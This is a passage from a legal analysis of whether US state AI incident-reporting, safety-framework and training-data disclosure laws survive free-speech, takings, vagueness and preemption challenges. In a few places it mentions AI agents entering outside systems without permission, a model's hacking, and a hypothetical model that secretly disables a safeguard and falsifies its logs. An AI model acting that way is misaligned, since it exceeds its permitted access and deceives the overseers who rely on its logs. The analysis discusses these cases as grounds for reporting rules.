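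Whether a disclosure requirement would survive a free-speech challenge probably depends on how much the state demands beyond description. A requirement to publish existing procedures has a reasonable chance of surviving. The free-speech objection would become much stronger if officials began rejecting frameworks because they disagreed with a company's view of the danger.

### Catastrophic-risk assessments

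The catastrophic-risk assessment is the duty in the state laws most exposed to a challenge based on *Sanchez*. To judge whether a model could help kill more than 50 people, a developer must predict what criminals will attempt, how well safeguards will work and what other models will be available. Each prediction involves uncertain future conditions, and some involve third parties.

A state could reply that an AI safety assessment is narrower than the climate assessment in SB 261. SB 261 required both predictions and value judgments, including how climate change should influence a company's business, whereas an AI developer has to make only predictions. The Ninth Circuit also did not rule out compelled reports on some risks in *NetChoice*, because it was mainly concerned about judgments on the content of speech.

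It isn't clear how much weight the *Sanchez* panel gave to prediction by itself. If SB 261 failed mainly because it asked for value judgments on a political subject, an engineering estimate of how often a safeguard fails may survive. If any contested forecast is enough to trigger strict scrutiny, many familiar reports could be at risk, including a chemical plant's estimate of what would happen if a tank burst. Courts would probably be reluctant to adopt the broader rule, but a judge could treat AI differently because the public debate about it is heated.

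Parts of an assessment are also plainly factual. Suppose a developer gives a model 200 questions about dangerous viruses and it answers 140 correctly. The score is a fact about how the company's own product performed, while the conclusion that the model poses "low" catastrophic risk is an opinion. If the law separates the two, a court could uphold the duty to report the score and block the duty to draw the conclusion.

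### Independent audits

Much of an audit is conduct: the developer opens its records, answers questions and lets an outsider inspect its controls. A state can argue that any effect on speech is incidental, as it is when a restaurant must let a health inspector into the kitchen. SB 253 also provides for outside assurance of emissions figures, so attaching an audit requirement to factual reporting is not unusual.

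Illinois's law is more open to challenge where it requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, even if the developer disagrees with the auditor. In *Full Value*, Brown mentions a Supreme Court decision that a state couldn't make a utility distribute someone else's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer could argue that having to publish the auditor's report is similar.

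The comparison isn't perfect, since the newsletter came from a third party with its own message, while the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published framework. A finding that the company did not run a test it promised is factual, but the auditor's view that the company's controls are inadequate is closer to an opinion. Illinois could reduce the problem by publishing the reports itself, so that developers don't have to publish criticism of themselves under their own names. The state would then have to pay for redaction and face disputes over what to remove.

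### Whether AI risk differs from climate risk

Supporters of AI laws could try to distinguish *Sanchez* by arguing that developers assess their own products. This clearly separates an AI assessment from Scope 3, but SB 261 also covered companies' own business, and it failed anyway. Supporters could also argue that developers control the risks they assess. A food company can't do much about rising sea levels, whereas a developer can retrain a model or decide not to release it. An AI assessment is therefore closer to the safety testing of a drug than to a forecast about the world economy. That should help, though the predictions in an assessment would still not be facts.

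Supporters could also point out that many developers already publish safety frameworks and risk assessments. This suggests that the duty isn't very burdensome, and it makes it awkward for those companies to claim that such documents are meaningless. But a company's right to publish these documents includes a right to stop publishing them. Under strict scrutiny, a company can also argue that the state may not need to compel developers to publish frameworks if they already do so voluntarily.

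The third distinction is the severity of the harm. Few state interests are as compelling as preventing mass death, and a judge is likely to give that weight. But the *Sanchez* panel assumed that California's interests in Scope 3 reporting were compelling and still found that the law failed because it wasn't narrowly tailored. A state would have to show that a written assessment makes a catastrophe less likely.

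Courts vary in how much evidence they require for this. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit called it "common sense" that collecting and publishing drug-price information would advance the state's goal, as Philomath News reported. Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect* quotes the court's finding that the drug market has "significant informational asymmetries", meaning that some participants know much more than others. These asymmetries are at least as significant in frontier AI, where outsiders often can't tell that an incident has occurred. In *Sanchez*, however, California had studies on companies' own emissions but none on Scope 3, and the requirement supported by studies fared better.

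No comparable study exists for AI safety assessments. For incident reporting, the closest evidence may be the fall in identity-theft complaints where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. A state can also argue more simply that officials can't warn other factories about a failure nobody has reported to them. It is much harder to show that publishing a risk assessment prevented a disaster.

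### Voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative

Two of the duties in *Sanchez* failed strict scrutiny partly because the court saw less restrictive alternatives. California could have publicized information that companies had already disclosed, or given them incentives to disclose more. Research on whether voluntary reporting works could therefore affect whether a mandate is constitutional.

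The existence of a less burdensome alternative matters more under strict scrutiny than under intermediate scrutiny. Business groups argued that California could have estimated companies' emissions itself. The court applied intermediate scrutiny to reports on companies' own emissions and rejected that argument as a reason to block them. It applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 reports and accepted state estimates as a less burdensome alternative. A state defending an AI law would need to show a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny it would have to explain why voluntary reporting isn't enough.

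A state defending mandatory incident reports could use the events of 2026 to argue that voluntary disclosure is not enough. Outsiders discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, and Google told the public about a model's hacking only after a newspaper had asked about it. In the rail industry, few companies joined a voluntary scheme even though it offered confidentiality. A state also can't estimate incidents from the outside, because the developer has the logs. This is a major difference from Scope 3, where the reporting company didn't have the data.

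Companies challenging a mandate could cite voluntary disclosures as evidence. Although no US law required it, OpenAI and Hugging Face promptly disclosed their breach, and Anthropic searched its own records for similar events and published what it found. The companies' lawyers could also argue that mandates don't reliably produce better information, because their record is mixed. Hospitals, for example, failed to report most of the events that state law covered.

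The evidence gives a state less support for compelling safety frameworks than for compelling incident reports, because several large developers published safety frameworks before any state required them to. By contrast, five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published no framework for reporting serious incidents when the Future of Life Institute reviewed them in 2025. A state could still argue that the voluntary safety frameworks were vague, or that companies could weaken them at will.

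A company challenging mandatory reporting may cite reformers' own proposals. A court might regard incentives such as safe harbors for good-faith reports, or the refundable deposit that Kolt and colleagues suggest, as a less restrictive alternative. The state would then have to show that these incentives wouldn't work on the companies with the most to hide, which is difficult to prove in advance because nobody can count incidents that remain secret.

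A state could gather the evidence through a pilot that offers developers a safe harbor for two years. If some still concealed serious incidents, the state would have a much better case for a mandate, but it would have weaker information about a fast-moving technology during those two years. A legislature that doesn't want to wait could instead record the known failures of voluntary disclosure before it passes a law, so that the state has evidence ready if a company seeks a preliminary injunction.

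The court's other suggested alternative to SB 261 was for California to regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. The equivalent for AI would be to require particular safeguards, or to ban the release of a model that fails a test. Such rules might appeal less to industry because, although they may compel less speech, they would restrict companies' conduct much more than a reporting duty does.

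### Drafting choices and their costs

Five months before *Sanchez*, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect disclosures to AI products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. The ruling makes this advice look sensible, but each recommended change removes some information. The legal effects in the table are inferences from the cases.

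| Drafting choice | How it lowers the legal risk | What it costs in information |
|---|---|---|
| Define a reportable event by what happened, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission | The developer doesn't have to predict a catastrophe | Dangerous behavior that leaves no such trace goes unreported |
| Replace the written reasons on the incident form with a list of categories to tick | The developer gives less opinion and admits less fault | Officials don't learn how the developer interpreted the event |
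| Require test methods and results instead of an overall risk rating | Scores are past facts about the company's own product | Readers must work out what the scores mean, and untested dangers don't appear |
| Let a developer describe its own procedures, including the absence of one | The company doesn't have to endorse the state's view | Frameworks are harder to compare, and some will say very little |
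| Have the state publish audit findings | The developer doesn't have to publish someone else's criticism | Publication may be slower, and the state may redact too much |
| Require logs and access for inspectors instead of written assessments | The law mainly regulates conduct | The state learns little unless it can hire skilled inspectors |

Replacing ratings with test results is probably the most useful of these changes. A law could require a developer to list the tests it ran for biological weapons, the version of the model it tested, the scores and the safeguards it then applied. Independent researchers could draw their own conclusions, and a developer that thought the danger was exaggerated wouldn't have to say otherwise. The main loss is the judgment of the people who know the model best. An engineer may have good reason to distrust a reassuring score, and a report limited to scores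 would leave that warning out. A law could make the developer's own interpretation optional, though the developers with the worst news might omit it.

A disclosure is easier to defend as commercial speech when it is connected to customers or investors. That defense is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, which have no customers but whose risks may be among the most important for regulators to understand. A state could argue that internal failures matter to investors, as emissions do, but that argument would support a public report much better than the confidential summaries that California now collects.

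The Ninth Circuit sent *Sanchez* back to the trial court to decide whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, companies may not have to report even the emissions that the Ninth Circuit found California could ask about. An AI law could reduce this risk, with almost no loss of information, by putting incident reports, frameworks and risk assessments in separate provisions and stating that each remains in force if a court blocks the others. A successful challenge to risk forecasts would then be less likely to end the duty to report a death.

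## Trade secrets, federal preemption and other legal objections

xAI's motion against AB 2013, California's training-data law, starts with property and turns to free speech second. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and xAI argues that making a company publish its trade secrets does exactly that. Developers could try the same argument against other AI laws, because incident reports and safety frameworks can also reveal methods they would rather keep from their rivals.

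### When disclosure takes property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret permanently loses its protection once it is published. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most companies do. Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, and patents don't cover most of the know-how behind better models.

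The Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' products. Whether that was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably expect it, and using or publishing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency could use the data. Monsanto could accept those terms or forgo registration, so it had no takings claim for data submitted under them.

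In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report their ingredients to the state, which could publish them. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. One thought that publishing a trade secret is always a taking because it destroys the owner's property. The other applied the usual balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

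xAI relies on both approaches. It claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size and its methods for cleaning them. AB 2013 offers no compensation and no way to mark anything as confidential. xAI also says it had no warning, because it began developing models in early 2023 and the bill didn't appear until January 2024.

Both Sokhansanj and Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) suggest that the claim could be stronger because the law reaches back to models released since 2022. This argument helps xAI less with Grok 3 and Grok 4, which it released in 2025, after the governor signed the law.

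The trial judge accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own were. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. xAI never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Its claim is also harder to prove because OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with the law, apparently without revealing much.

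### Why confidential filing and redaction weaken the claim

SB 53 is much less exposed to this claim than AB 2013. Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and incident reports go only to the state. A company that gives an agency a secret in confidence can still use it to compete, so it loses little under either approach in *Philip Morris*.

Under *Monsanto*, however, a state that promises confidentiality gives developers a reasonable expectation of it. If California later published old incident reports in full, developers could claim compensation for any trade secrets in them, much as Monsanto could for its data from 1972 to 1978. A legislature that may eventually want to publish reports, for example once developers have fixed a flaw, should therefore say so at the start.

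Musser recommends this kind of clarity but isn't sure how far it will help. Some scholars think a company has no claim if the government never promised secrecy. Others argue that the government can't make a company give up property as a condition of getting a license. Disclosing incident reports may be harder to defend than disclosing pesticide data, because Monsanto got a registration in return and a developer that reports an accident gets nothing.

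Musser also suggests giving companies a way to claim compensation, which may be the most practical protection for a state. The Massachusetts law had no such procedure, and the court struck it down entirely. The pesticide statute sent disputes to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court approved. With a similar procedure, a dispute over one secret would probably lead to a payment rather than invalidate the whole reporting law. States could also invoke their traditional freedom to limit property rights to protect public health or respond to an emergency. That argument is stronger for requiring a report on a dangerous model than for requiring a list of datasets.

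### Thresholds too vague to enforce

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties and less in laws that affect speech. A duty to report incidents has both features, so it isn't clear how strict a court would be.

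AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. The judge countered that xAI "seems to understand and use with ease 'dataset' throughout its Complaint" (quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law*). According to PPC Land, the judge also thought that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. It remained unclear, for example, whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but xAI hadn't alleged that it operated any. The judge found the record too limited to conclude that the vagueness claim would probably succeed.

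xAI did win one point that could help other companies. California argued that it had no standing to sue, but the judge found a credible risk of enforcement, because xAI had published only a limited summary and the state wouldn't rule out taking action. A developer may therefore be able to challenge an unclear reporting threshold without waiting for a fine.

A few hard cases don't make a reporting threshold too vague. "Death or bodily injury" is clear enough. SB 53's deception category, with its test of "materially increased catastrophic risk", is more open to a vagueness challenge, as is the law's unclear treatment of catastrophes that happen only in part. In such cases, a court might well excuse a developer that had made a reasonable judgment and leave the rest of the definition in force. The state could reduce the problem by publishing examples.

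### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, but this privilege doesn't cover companies. A company therefore can't invoke it to avoid filing an incident report, even one that describes how its AI agents broke into someone else's computers. The Supreme Court denied corporations the privilege in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), partly because a state that grants a company its powers may check how the company uses them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that person.

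Individuals have more protection against self-incrimination, but *California v. Byers* (1971) shows its limits. California required drivers involved in accidents that damaged property to stop and give their name and address. Prosecutors charged Byers with passing another car unsafely and failing to stop, and he argued that identifying himself would have exposed him to prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. Four justices reasoned that the law existed mainly to settle civil liability, that it applied to all drivers rather than a group suspected of crime, and that a name and address are neutral information. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the risk of self-incrimination was real but that the state's need for the information outweighed it.

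A law that made individual engineers report AI accidents would have a similar purpose, since most such accidents probably aren't crimes. But an incident report requires much more than a name, and an engineer who had to explain in writing why they had disabled a safeguard would have a better claim than Byers did. The state laws avoid most of this difficulty by making the developer responsible for the report, since the developer can have someone other than that engineer write it. The developer has no Fifth Amendment privilege, so only a safe harbor could keep its report out of a prosecution.

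### Regulating companies in other states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or burden interstate trade too heavily. xAI invoked this rule in a separate lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

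*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the objection much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state can't pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, and five voted to dismiss the case. Most of them still thought courts could strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits, so a weaker version of the objection survives.

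AI reporting laws look easier to defend than the pork law. They treat developers from every state alike, and they require a report without changing how anyone builds a model. Sending the same report to another state costs a frontier developer little. A state would have more trouble defending a requirement to report an incident with no local connection, such as the factory death in Europe described earlier. But California could reply that factories in the state may be running the same model.

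### The December 2025 executive order

In his executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump also complained that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. He directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that may make companies "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". Incident reporting laws are therefore possible targets.

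Under the order, a state with an onerous law would also lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's evaluation, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must begin considering whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI that overrides conflicting state laws.

None of this displaces a state law by itself. Federal statutes override conflicting state laws under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, but only Congress can pass them. An executive order tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. An agency's rule can also override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, and it isn't obvious that the Federal Communications Commission has authority over AI models. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the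 order has a real effect on a state law only after the Commerce Department refers the law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction. Until then, a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would still be breaking the law.

The attorney general announced the task force in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), dated January 9. The Commerce Department's evaluation was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but Jenner & Block reported in a May newsletter that it still hadn't appeared. The FCC's deadline depends on that evaluation, so the delay also holds up any federal reporting standard.

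On April 24 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The case therefore didn't test the order's claim about compelled disclosure. Colorado has since replaced the law with a less onerous one. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states had still passed new AI laws. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July.

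### What Congress might put in place of the state laws

Congress can override state AI laws directly, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which is much narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

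The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the federal reporting duty that would replace the states' rules. Developers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

| Feature | California, New York and Illinois | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | State authorities | The federal center, and any state attorney general who asks for them |
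| Usual deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Actual harm | Necessary, except in the deception category | Not necessary |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Not included |
| Minimum revenue | None | $50 million a year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate one |

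The draft would fix the largest gap in the state laws, because a developer would have to report some events that hurt nobody. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified. But the draft leaves out deception, so a developer might not have to report a model that secretly disabled a safeguard and falsified its logs. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the penalties may be weaker than the states', because several violations on one day could cost more under state law. But a developer that filed a single report 30 days late could face up to $30 million under the draft, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.

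The sponsors want the federal duty to replace those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also override AB 2013, which would leave xAI with little to challenge for three years.

The draft's effect on other state laws is less clear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that "development" means what a developer does before deployment, such as training and testing, and that the draft exempts laws about what happens afterwards. A state could therefore argue that it may still require reports of accidents involving released models. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, so a state couldn't save a rule about training just by calling it a rule about sales. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far but opposes it as written, mainly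 because it would block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

A federal law would settle the interstate-commerce objection but not the others. The First Amendment and the Takings Clause also bind Congress, so a company could challenge a federal duty to assess catastrophic risk for much the same reasons as a state one. The House draft would impose disclosure duties nationwide, even though the president's order treats duties of that kind as constitutionally suspect.

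In July, lawmakers introduced a stand-alone House bill, drawn from the draft, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Neither the draft nor the bill appears to have become law.

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, whereas the House draft would license auditors. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The new wording will determine whether developers would still have to report incidents to California, New York and Illinois.
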